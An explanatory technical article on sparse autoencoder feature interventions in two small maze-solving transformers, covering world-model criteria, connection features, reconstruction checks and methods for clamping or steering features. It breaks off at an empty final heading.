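# Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interventions in Planning Transformers: Causal Validity and Evidence for World Models

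## Maze-solving transformers, sparse autoencoders and world models

In a feature intervention, researchers change the value of one component of a neural network's internal activity while the network runs, then compare the new output with the original. The component usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a small number of active features. Networks that plan routes suit the method well because researchers can check unambiguously whether a route fits a given map.

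Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, ran the experiment on two small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that solve mazes written as text. In one, a single feature tracked whether the text listed a connection between the cells (1,2) and (1,3). When they increased that feature's activation in a maze without the connection, the network planned its route as though the two cells were connected.

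The more ambitious explanation is that the network holds a map of the maze and computes its route from it, so changing the map changes the route. A simpler one is that the edit made the token for (1,3) more likely after the token for (1,2), with no map involved. The network may also have made an error. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained an earlier generation of such networks. Without any intervention, the best of them reached the target in 99.2% of its attempts on 6×6 mazes but kept to the open passages in only 84.0%. On its own, then, a path through a wall is weak evidence of a map.

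### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table, and each position in the sequence keeps one vector all the way through the network. That vector is the residual stream at the position. Every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

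$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $t$ is the position, $\ell$ is the layer, $a$ is the output of the attention heads, and $m$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that attention heads read from and write to. Because layers only add to the stream, anything a researcher puts into it after the first layer stays available to later layers unless one of them adds its opposite.

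Only attention moves information between positions in the network. In each attention head, the vector at position $t$ yields a query, while the vectors at $t$ and all earlier positions yield keys and values. The head scores each of those positions by the dot product of query and key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream at $t$. In a tokenized maze, every semicolon has the same token vector, so if the stream at one semicolon carries information about two particular cells, an attention head must have copied it there.

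The scores also need some way to take account of order, and the two maze networks differ in how they get it. One has learned position embeddings: a table with one trained vector per position, which the network adds to the token vector at the very start. The other has rotary embeddings, which leave the stream alone and rotate each query and key through angles proportional to its position. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel,

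$$(R_s q)\cdot(R_t k) = q \cdot R_{t-s}\,k,$$

so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are and not on where in the sequence they stand. Learned embeddings therefore mix position into the same vector that later has to carry the maze. They also have a hard limit in practice, since the table's entries for positions that no training sequence reached never learn anything useful.

### A maze as a line of text

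The mazes come from the software library maze-dataset. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) first described the library, and *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, October 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of it. The format gives every cell of the grid its own token, which makes it easy to look up how a network treats a given cell.

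The token sequence starts with a list of connections, which are pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. The origin, the target and the path follow, each between its own opening and closing markers. Every connection takes four tokens: a cell, a double-arrow connector, a second cell and a semicolon, as in (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ;. At test time the network receives everything up to the marker that opens the path, then repeatedly adds its most probable next token until it produces the marker that closes the path.

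Spies and colleagues generated mazes with a randomized depth-first search that never closes a loop. Such a maze is a tree, and a tree over $n$ cells has $n-1$ connections, because every cell after the first joins through exactly one. Each connection takes four tokens, so a fully connected 5×5 maze has 24 connections and a list of 96 tokens. A 6×6 maze has 35 connections and 140 tokens, and a 7×7 maze has 48 and 192. One marker precedes the list at position 0, so the $k$-th semicolon is always at position $4k$. Researchers can therefore edit the network's activity at the semicolons without searching for them.

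The library shuffles the list, so its order carries no information. Each pair can be written in either order, so one 5×5 maze has $24! \times 2^{24}$ possible lists, about $10^{31}$. A network can't get far by memorizing them. It has to treat the list as a set while keeping track of the groups of four, which show which cells are paired.

In the example maze that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues print, with the origin at (1,3) and the target at (2,3), a wall separates the two neighbouring cells and the only route between them runs through 16 of the 25 cells. A door in that wall would shorten the route to two cells. But adding this door would be a poor test of the ambitious answer, because an edit that merely raised the probability of (2,3) straight after (1,3) would produce the same route whether or not the network had a map of the maze. A door several steps from the origin is more informative,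 because the route has to turn towards it before reaching it.

Because the mazes have no loops, each also has only one correct path. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) used the same library but gave language models mazes with loops, in a similar list format, so several routes can be valid.

### Stan and Terry

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers with different settings and kept the most accurate one for each of two types of position embedding. They nicknamed these models Stan and Terry.

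| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position embeddings | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Maze-solving accuracy | 96.6% | 94.3% |

The parameter counts differ by 262,144 (512 × 512), the size of Stan's position table. The difference in the number of heads therefore adds no parameters, since each network divides the same total width among its heads.

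The training mazes were fully connected 5×5 grids and sparsely connected 6×6 grids, both placed inside a 7×7 lattice. Every cell token of the lattice therefore appeared in training, which left full 7×7 mazes as a test of generalization, and Stan failed it. In the sweep, only networks with rotary embeddings had any success on mazes with more connections than the training mazes had. Spies and colleagues attribute Stan's failure to its learned position embeddings, so Stan has trouble with a long list of connections whatever maze it describes.

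Spies and colleagues, who presented this work at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, studied only two networks, so their findings may not generalize. Stan and Terry also differ in the number of attention heads as well as in position embeddings, and presumably in their random starting weights, so any contrast between them may not be due to the embeddings.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

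The simplest way for a network to store a fact is to give it a direction in the residual stream. The further the vector points along that direction, the more strongly the fact is present. In 512 dimensions, only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. As Millière and Buckner explain, this overlap causes some interference between features. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

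Superposition makes single coordinates of the stream hard to interpret, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo it. In the usual design, an encoder maps a residual-stream vector $x$ to a longer code $f$, and a decoder maps the code back:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, the one that feature $i$ writes to. Training adjusts the matrices, biases and directions to minimize

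$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. It also pulls the active ones somewhat below the values that would rebuild $x$ best, a side effect known as shrinkage. Whatever the reconstruction misses is the SAE error,

$$e = x - \hat{x}.$$

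The network's original vector is $\hat{x} + e$, so a researcher who edits a feature and passes on only the edited reconstruction also removes $e$.

Spies and colleagues trained one SAE for each network on the residual stream just after the first layer. Each SAE had 2,048 features, four times the width of the stream, and was trained with a sparsity weight of 0.01. They used ghost gradients to keep features from becoming permanently inactive during training. On average, about 21 features were active at a time in Terry's SAE and about 28 in Stan's, a little over one per cent of the total.

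The reconstruction error was small. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction left the average error on tokens unchanged to two decimals, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. This is a weaker check for Terry, because replacing the stream with zeros raised its error only to 8.52, compared with 8.61 for Stan. The networks also reportedly behaved the same with the reconstruction in place, which is more reassuring.

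Superposition may not be what makes an SAE useful here. A 7×7 lattice has 84 possible connections, 42 horizontal and 42 vertical, and the 512-dimensional residual stream has room for about six times that many orthogonal directions. The stream also has to store other information, such as which token is at the position and, in Stan, where that position is. But the better argument for the SAE, which Spies and colleagues also make, is that it doesn't require a guess about how the network encodes the maze. A supervised method looks for the encoding the researcher had in mind. With the SAE, they could use decision trees afterwards to find which features corresponded to which connections.

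### Decodable, used and complete

Spies and colleagues follow Millière and Buckner in defining a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and is "causally efficacious", meaning that the network's output depends on it. In a maze, the structure is which cells connect to which. Researchers dispute whether this definition is sufficient, and some definitions also require the ability to predict what actions will do, but it has the advantage that experiments can test its two conditions separately.

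Decoding can test part of the first condition. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues did this in their earlier networks with linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained on the residual stream. Each probe $p$ covers one side of one cell and predicts a wall there when $p \cdot x > 0.5$, where $x$ is the residual stream vector at the marker that opens the path. In the best networks, the probes recovered the walls from this single vector with more than 90% accuracy. Some of that accuracy is trivial, because 24 of the 144 cell sides on a 6×6 grid lie on the outer edge, where there is always a wall. Even so, the vector evidently contained most of the maze's layout.

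Decoding a map of the maze from a network does not show that the network uses the map. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. The maze study gives another reason for caution, because in a sweep over many networks, some solved mazes well even though the probes found no linear map in them. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues found that the map became decodable at the same stage of training at which performance improved most sharply, and they called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" for a causal role. That assessment seems right, since the two changes may have had a common cause.

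Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these distinctions into equations. Applied to Stan or Terry, their scheme starts with a maze $w$, which the tokenizer $\alpha$ turns into text. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the text into an internal state $z$, and the remaining layers, $f_2$, turn $z$ into an output. The candidate world model $M$ could be a list of 84 yes-or-no entries, one per possible connection. It is decodable if some simple function $g$, for example a linear one, recovers it from the internal state:

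$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi_1(w),$$

where $\varphi_1(w)$ is the true list of connections.

To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues add the condition that no equally simple function should recover $M$ directly from the input. This condition matters for mazes because the input is already a list of connections. A rule can detect a given connection without a neural network by checking the three tokens before a semicolon, adding one point for each of the connection's two cells, and setting the threshold between one and two points. So a feature that is active at a semicolon whenever the preceding connection is (1,2) ↔ (1,3) might be little more than a copy of the input. A map of the whole maze in one vector is harder to recover this way, since points from different connections in a shuffled list get mixed together.

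This is why so much rests on use. In the terms of Li and colleagues, $M$ is causal if it fixes some aspect of the output:

$$h\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big).$$

The function $h$ picks out the aspect, such as whether the route passes between (1,2) and (1,3), and $\varphi_2$ predicts it from $M$ alone. Their standard example is a network trained on product reviews, in which one neuron followed the sentiment of the text. When its discoverers held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive ones. The neuron controlled the sentiment without determining the next character. Raising a connection feature is the same type of experiment. As Li and colleagues recommend, it tests the equation on altered states as well as on those that ordinary mazes produce. It also meets a requirement that Millière and Buckner take from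 philosophical theories of representation, that a representation must be capable of being wrong, because the edited stream encodes a connection that the maze doesn't have.

A complete model is a much stronger claim. It requires that $M$ fix the entire output, so that

$$f_2(z) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

and nothing else in $z$ matters. The 84 connections cannot satisfy this in any maze-solver that works, because the route also depends on the origin, the target and the steps already taken. With those added to $M$, completeness would still rule out every shortcut and rule of thumb that the network might use alongside its map. Li and colleagues expect exact completeness only in networks with simple synthetic tasks, and they treat an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour. A successful edit at one door supports the claim of use for that door. It leaves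 open how much of the route-finding runs through the map.

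## Finding the features that encode the maze

To add a connection to the maze represented inside Stan or Terry, a researcher has to know which of the SAE's 2,048 features encodes that connection and where in the sequence to change it. Spies and colleagues traced how the first layer's attention heads move information about the maze. Separately, they trained SAEs and looked for features that predicted particular connections. They then checked whether the two sets of results agreed.

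### Attention heads that copy the two cells

At each semicolon, some heads in the first layer attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection that just ended. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, as do three of Stan's eight (heads 3, 5 and 7, counting from zero).

Stan's attention heads divide the cells by parity. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Head 3 attends mostly to even cells and head 7 to odd ones, while head 5 often splits its attention and sometimes attends to the odd cell in place of head 7. Neighbouring cells always differ in parity, so every connection has one cell for head 3 and one for heads 5 and 7. Information about both cells therefore reaches the semicolon, whichever cell the list names first.

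Stan's weights go some way to explaining the pattern. In the first layer, the vector at each position is a token vector plus a position vector, so apart from a normalization step the attention score splits into four terms:

$$q_t \cdot k_s = q^{\text{tok}}_t \cdot k^{\text{tok}}_s + q^{\text{pos}}_t \cdot k^{\text{pos}}_s + q^{\text{tok}}_t \cdot k^{\text{pos}}_s + q^{\text{pos}}_t \cdot k^{\text{tok}}_s$$

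Spies and colleagues computed the pure token and pure position terms. With a semicolon as the query, the token term favours cells of the head's own parity. The position term, which they plotted for head 3, has a band of high values at every fourth position, which probably explains the reach of one or three places.

They also examined what the heads add to the residual stream. When a head attends to a token with vector $t$, it adds $W_{OV}\,t$, scaled by the attention weight, where $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. In Stan, the lengths of these vectors form the same chessboard when laid out on the grid. In Terry, the pattern is faint, and each head favours one parity in some regions of the maze.

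Beyond position 100, the same heads in Stan attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. The list for a full 5×5 maze ends at position 96, so the shift starts just past that length. Late in a long list, a semicolon therefore seems to hold the connection before the one it closes, and searching for a connection's feature at its own semicolon would miss it. This may partly explain why Stan fails on longer lists.

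### From SAE features to connections

Attention patterns show where information about a connection ends up, but they don't separate it from everything else in the vector at that position. To isolate it, Spies and colleagues used the SAEs, which they trained for about a million steps. The SAEs take as input the residual stream after the whole first block, when the block's feed-forward network has also processed the attention heads' output. Most features in both SAEs were diffuse and hard to interpret, so the researchers still had to pick out the connection features.

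Spies and colleagues first tried the obvious method, running the model on mazes with and without a given connection and seeing which features differed. This worked for some connections and failed for others. The relevant features did not all change by the same amount, and many other features changed alongside them. One reason is that adding or removing a connection can change the correct route, which also changes features that track the route.

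They switched to decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example using a series of yes-or-no questions, here of the form "is feature 250 above this value?", and training picks the questions that best separate the two classes. For each connection, they used 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without it. The tree had to predict whether the connection was present, using the SAE's code at the semicolon immediately after it. This position helps because the origin and target come after the list, so the network cannot yet have any information about the route.

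In Terry, each connection had a single feature that predicted it almost perfectly. Feature 250, for instance, encodes the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) from the opening example. Since each SAE feature has one fixed direction, Terry in effect has one direction in the residual stream for each possible connection. This is surprising because Terry's attention heads look muddled compared with Stan's.

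Stan's trees needed two features for each connection. One was specific to the connection, and the other was feature 1422, which appeared in the trees for all connections. The specific feature for (4,4) ↔ (4,5) responded to the pair in either order, as it should. Spies and colleagues describe feature 1422 as a "somewhat generic 'semicolon' feature" and call the arrangement a compositional code, because two features together represent one connection. A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same arrangement, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's training. It could still be an accident of Stan's training, and only a second network with learned position embeddings could rule that out.

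The word "generic" may also be too strong for feature 1422. If all the examples came from semicolons, a feature with the same value at every semicolon could not help a decision tree tell one connection from another, so its value presumably varies with the connection or with the position in the list. Spies and colleagues find its strongest activations harder to interpret than those of the connection features. They speculate that the compositional code arises because Stan separates position from the maze imperfectly. That explanation is consistent with this variation, but they have not tested it.

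If two features carry the same information, a decision tree may use only one of them. The trees therefore identify features that are sufficient to predict a connection, but other features may also encode it, which matters for later experiments.

### Why probe directions may have failed

Researchers had tried to edit mazes inside a transformer before. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on a 12-layer network, where the probes worked best at layer 2, but they reported no interventions. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues on the same networks, listed studying the causal role of the structures as a next step. The later paper by Spies and colleagues mentions that interventions along probe directions had failed, but gives no numbers.

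They think the compositional code explains the failure. Suppose that semicolons after a particular connection differ from other semicolons by a certain amount in both features. The average difference between the two groups is then

$$\Delta x = \delta_c\, d_c + \delta_g\, d_g,$$

where $d_c$ is the direction of the connection feature, $d_g$ is the direction of feature 1422, and $\delta_c$ and $\delta_g$ are the average differences in their values. A probe that learns to tell the groups apart will generally pick up some of both. Its output is a single direction, so a researcher who adds a multiple of that direction to the stream changes both features and has no way to change one alone. An SAE gives each feature its own dial.

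This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In a real maze the two features change together, so an edit that moved both in their natural proportion should imitate a real connection fairly well. The explanation therefore requires the probe's proportions to be wrong. They could be, because a probe is trained to find the direction that classifies best, which need not match the natural difference. The earlier probes also read a different network at a different position, the marker that opens the path, where nobody has shown that a two-part code exists. By then the information may already have been copied to other positions, which would make an edit at the marker too late. A direct test would be to train probes on Stan's semicolons and compare edits along the probe directions with edits to the SAE features.

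### Comparing the features with the attention heads

If the attention heads build the representation of a connection and the SAE recovers it, the SAE feature should match the heads' output. Spies and colleagues checked this in two ways.

For Stan, they compared directions. From the attention side, they computed the vector that heads 3, 5 and 7 should write for a given connection,

$$v = \sum_{h}\sum_{c} a^h_c\, W^h_{OV}\, t_c,$$

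where $c$ runs over the connection's two cells, $t_c$ is the token vector of a cell, and $a^h_c$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to it, averaged over 100 examples. From the SAE side, they took the direction of the connection feature and added feature 1422's direction with a coefficient of −0.6:

$$u = d_c - 0.6\, d_g.$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ had a high cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity disappeared without the correction for feature 1422.

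Spies and colleagues chose −0.6 because it gave the best match, so fitting accounts for some of the agreement, but it can't account for much. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in size, and tuning one coefficient barely raises that. If $d_c - 0.6\,d_g$ points the way the heads write, the negative coefficient implies that $d_c$ by itself points partly along the shared direction, $d_g$. Raising Stan's connection feature would then also push the stream some way along $d_g$. On this reading, an SAE edit in Stan has some of the problem that supposedly spoiled the probes, although a researcher can at least see the side effect and correct for it.

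A comparison of directions can also miss a real link between the heads and the SAE features. The features may differ slightly from the vectors that the heads write and still serve the same function, and the feed-forward network may have changed the representation before it reaches the SAE. So Spies and colleagues also patched the heads' outputs. In mazes that contained a given connection, they replaced one head's output at the connection's semicolon with that head's average output in mazes without the connection. They repeated this for each head over 500 examples and recorded how much the connection's SAE features changed.

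The features depended on the heads that the attention analysis had picked out. In Stan, the effects of patching even reproduced the chessboard, and each head mattered for its own cells. Spies and colleagues scaled each head's effects so that the largest was 100%, which shows where each head matters but hides how strong it is compared with the others. In Terry, patching also had noticeable effects, but they showed no clear pattern.

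Patching is the better evidence of the two because it involves an intervention, requires no fitted coefficient, and links the heads to the features in both networks. But it only measures what happens inside the first layer, so it shows how the features arise but not whether any of the five remaining layers uses them.

### How much the reconstruction check shows

When Spies and colleagues edit a feature, they replace the residual stream with the SAE's edited reconstruction. A poor reconstruction could therefore change the route on its own, and the edit would get the credit. *From Activation to Intervention* makes the same point about vision models. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the original vector and adding only the change due to the chosen feature. If the feature has value $z_k$ and direction $w_k$, scaling it by $\gamma$ gives

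$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k,$$

which leaves the SAE error in place and returns exactly the original vector when $\gamma = 1$. The maze experiments had no such protection, so a lot depends on the quality of the reconstruction.

| | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the stream (L2) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Token error, original stream | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, SAE reconstruction | 8.18 | 6.35 |
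| Token error, stream set to zero | 8.52 | 8.61 |

Spies and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the SAEs capture all the relevant information in the stream. Although they do not make this distinction, the evidence seems weaker for Terry, whose token error rises by only 0.34 when the whole stream is set to zero, compared with 2.26 for Stan. The check still has some value, since two values that agree to two decimals differ by less than 0.01, which is under 3% of the increase for Terry and under 0.5% for Stan.

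A bigger worry is that the paper never defines the token error. The natural guess is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. The published parameter counts work out exactly for a vocabulary of 60 tokens, on which uniform guessing would score $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$. Both maze-solvers would then be much worse than guessing. That could happen if the average includes the list of connections, whose shuffled order makes most tokens unpredictable, and if the networks never learned to predict that list. The best of the earlier maze networks was trained this way, on the path tokens only. In that case the error mostly reflects predictions that have nothing to do with solving the maze. The digits 6.35 also appear in Stan's column as both the token error and the L2 error, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

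A more convincing check would be to compare how many mazes the networks solve with and without the reconstruction. Spies and colleagues say that behaviour did not change, and they show a maze in which Terry takes the same path with the unedited reconstruction as without it. This is the right kind of evidence, and anyone repeating the experiment should report it for a whole test set. They should also compare each edited run with a run on the unedited reconstruction, so that any damage from the SAE appears in both.

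### When a matching feature does nothing

An SAE feature can be causally inert, meaning that removing it has no effect on what it supposedly represents, even when the feature matches a concept almost perfectly and the SAE reconstructs the stream well. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies how this happens in a toy network with known features.

The network takes 32 numbers, each of which is zero 95% of the time, compresses them into 8 and tries to restore the original 32:

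$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training gave less weight to each successive number, and the network represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8-number states, keeping only the $k$ largest entries of the code. One SAE was good ($k=4$) and one was deliberately poor ($k=13$). Bal matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the closest direction, treating opposite directions as the same. By the usual standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counts as a successful match.

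For each match, Bal presented the true feature alone in 500 samples and checked whether the SAE feature ever became active. Bal then zeroed the SAE feature to test whether the network's output depended on it, and forced it on in samples without the true feature to test whether it could steer the output. In the good SAE, all 22 matches passed the 0.90 standard, but two of the matching features never became active, despite similarities above 0.9999. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features never became active.

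Bal's abstract misleadingly presents the latter figure as "up to 77%" of the features that pass the standard. The 77% is a share of all 22 pairs, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 inert pairs as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. In a second run with fully reproducible arithmetic, the results for the poor SAE were very different, with 18 of 22 matches passing and three of those inert. This smaller figure is more credible. The good SAE again had two inert matches out of 22.

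An SAE feature can be useless for detecting a true feature and still be very effective for changing it. This happened because the network, with 22 features in 8 dimensions, stored some of them in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair, and because an SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, it became active for only one member. SAE feature 78, for instance, was active in every sample with true feature 1 and in none with true feature 8, though its direction matched both almost perfectly apart from sign. Zeroing it did not affect true feature 8, but when Bal pushed the state backwards along the same direction, the output for true feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

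*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) draws the same distinction between reading, which the encoder does, and writing, which depends on the feature's direction, so evidence about one does not settle the other. Bal's numbers come from a tiny artificial network, with one training run per SAE in the reproducible version. A trial on the language model GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower standard of 0.5 for a match, produced only seven matches, one of them inert. The inert match shows that the problem can occur in a real model, but seven matches are far too few to estimate how often it does.

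The maze features are fairly safe from this failure. Spies and colleagues selected them by their activity, and a feature that never becomes active cannot help a decision tree. The maze networks also have far more dimensions than connections, so there is less pressure to store connections as opposite pairs. The danger for them is that a decision tree would select a feature that is active after exactly the right connection even if its direction had no effect on the later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which edits to SAE features changed behaviour in ways that their activation contexts did not predict. Terry's feature 250 is active after (1,2) ↔ (1,3), but finding out whether it affects the route requires changing it.

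## Choosing the value and position of an intervention

Before changing feature 250 in Terry, a researcher has to choose a new value, the tokens to apply it to, and how to handle the SAE error. An intervention can fail because the feature has no effect on the route, or because the edit was too weak, too strong or in the wrong place.

### Four ways to edit a feature

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position, $\hat{x}$ its SAE reconstruction, $f$ the feature's current value and $d$ its direction, a vector of length one. Clamping the feature to a chosen value $v$ and passing on the edited reconstruction gives

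$$x' = \hat{x} + (v - f)\,d.$$

Spies and colleagues edited Stan and Terry this way. The method assumes that the reconstruction keeps everything the later layers need, which is plausible for the maze networks but often false for language models. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that removing the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupts the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

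The alternative is to keep the error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activity, so up to 35% could be missing from a reconstruction. When they clamped a feature, they left the SAE error in place:

$$x' = x + (v - f)\,d.$$

Edited activations with and without the SAE error differ by exactly that error. Keeping the error is the better default, because any change in the output must then come from the edit. Suppression can be an exception if the error contains some of the feature's signal, since that part still reaches the later layers after the researcher sets the feature to zero. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error term as optional, and running a suppression with and without it would show whether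 it matters.

Multiplying a feature by a factor $\gamma$, as *From Activation to Intervention* did, is the same as clamping it to $v = \gamma f$. This only affects features that are already active, because any multiple of zero is zero.

A simpler edit adds a multiple of the direction and ignores the feature's current value:

$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

This method requires a direction but no encoder. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether AI agents can find SAE features that steer a language model. The benchmark calibrated $\alpha$ for the agents' submitted features on five held-out prompts to limit degenerate text, and compared each edit with one of the same length in a random direction.

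If a feature's activation is zero, adding $\alpha = v$ gives the same result as clamping it to $v$ and keeping the reconstruction error. If the feature is already active, the two edits differ. Clamping to zero removes exactly the current activation, while a fixed negative $\alpha$ removes too much where the feature is weak and too little where it is strong. Addition is therefore fine for activating a feature, but clamping is safer for suppressing one.

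Clamping can also lower a feature that is already above the target. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, tested a variant that changes only values below the target and found no significant effect on steering performance.

The remaining option is an interchange intervention, which copies the feature's value from a run on another input:

$$x' = x + \big(f(x_{\text{source}}) - f(x)\big)\,d.$$

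Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". They take a component's value from the plural input, insert it while the model runs on the singular one, and measure how far the model's output shifts from "is" towards "are". When they have only one input, they set the component to zero instead.

An interchange intervention is the best choice for testing what a feature does in ordinary operation, because the network itself produced the inserted value. Each feature can also receive its own value, which would help with Stan's compositional code because a researcher could copy the connection feature and feature 1422 together. The two inputs must differ only in the relevant respect, and their positions must correspond. For mazes, the researcher would have to keep the shuffled list in the same order in both runs and take the value from the semicolon after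 the connection in question. The source should also be an input that the network handles normally. This is a problem for Stan, because adding a connection to a full 5×5 maze makes the list longer than any full 5×5 list Stan saw in training.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has two features and no bias. The connection feature has direction (1, 0). The second feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5, so it contributes (3, 4). The SAE error is (0.5, −0.2). Without the connection, the stream is (3.5, 3.8). With the connection feature at its natural value of 4, it is (7.5, 3.8).

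| Edit | Switching on, from (3.5, 3.8) | Switching off, from (7.5, 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 4 or 0, reconstruction only | (7.0, 4.0) | (3.0, 4.0) |
| Clamp to 4 or 0, error kept | (7.5, 3.8) | (3.5, 3.8) |
| Add or subtract 6 along the direction | (9.5, 3.8) | (1.5, 3.8) |
| Copy a value of 3.6 or 0 from another input | (7.1, 3.8) | (3.5, 3.8) |
| Set the whole component along the direction to 4 or 0 | (4.0, 3.8) | (0.0, 3.8) |

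Clamping the feature and keeping the SAE's reconstruction error turns each natural vector exactly into the other. Clamping with the reconstruction alone gives a vector that differs from the target by the SAE error, and adding or subtracting 6 overshoots by 2.

The last row shows a version of clamping that uses no encoder. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes it as a formula that, for a direction of length one, becomes

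$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\,d + v\,d.$$

This removes everything that points along $d$, whatever its source. In the example, the stream without the connection already has a component of 3.5 along $d$, of which 3 comes from the second feature. The connection contributes another 4, but setting the component to 4 adds only 0.5, and switching the connection off removes 7.5. The SAE's encoder avoids both mistakes by estimating how much of the component belongs to each feature.

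Even a well-chosen value has side effects when directions overlap. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so raising the connection feature by 4 also raises the stream's dot product with the second direction by 2.4. This changes the input to any later component that reads the second direction. Stan's connection features may affect feature 1422 in this way, and none of these edits would avoid the effect, because they all move the stream along $d$.

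### Which positions to edit

Feature values belong to particular token positions, so a complete description of an intervention includes a set of positions $P$:

$$x'_t = \hat{x}_t + (v - f_t)\,d \quad \text{for } t \in P.$$

*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) explicitly defines the set of tokens to edit and includes every token in its steering experiments. After the edit, its SAE keeps only a fixed number of the features with the largest values. Raising one feature can therefore push out the weakest of the others, and the SAE may discard the edited feature if its new value is too small.

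In the maze networks, the semicolons are the natural place to intervene, since the first layer collects each connection there. To remove (1,2) ↔ (1,3), a researcher can set its feature to zero at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues set it to zero at every semicolon and report that this made little difference, because the feature is almost always exactly zero at the other semicolons. Editing every semicolon also has an advantage in Stan beyond position 100, where a semicolon seems to hold the previous connection instead of its own.

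Adding a connection is harder because an absent connection has no semicolon of its own. Spies and colleagues therefore switched the feature on at every semicolon. In a full 5×5 maze, this encodes the new connection at 24 semicolons, each of which also encodes a different connection. If the maze actually contained the extra connection, only one of its 25 semicolons would encode it.

How much this repetition matters depends on how later attention heads read the list. Suppose that a head at a path token gives attention weight $A_t$ to position $t$. The amount of the feature that it collects is

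$$r = \sum_t A_t f_t.$$

If the head spreads its attention evenly over the semicolons, it collects $v/25$ in the real maze and $v$ after the intervention. If it attends only to semicolons that carry the connection's feature, it collects $v$ in both cases, because its attention weights still sum to one when they are divided among 24 matching semicolons in the edited run. Spies and colleagues analysed only the first layer's attention heads, so it is unclear which description fits the later ones.

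A simple check would be to switch the feature on at one semicolon, then at several, then at all of them. A more conservative design would replace an existing connection with the new one. The researcher would choose a dead end far from the route and, at its semicolon, set the dead end's feature to zero and the new connection's feature to its natural value. The number of encoded connections would stay the same, and each semicolon would still encode only one. This requires changing two features in Terry, while in Stan feature 1422 might also need a new value.

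### What counts as "on"

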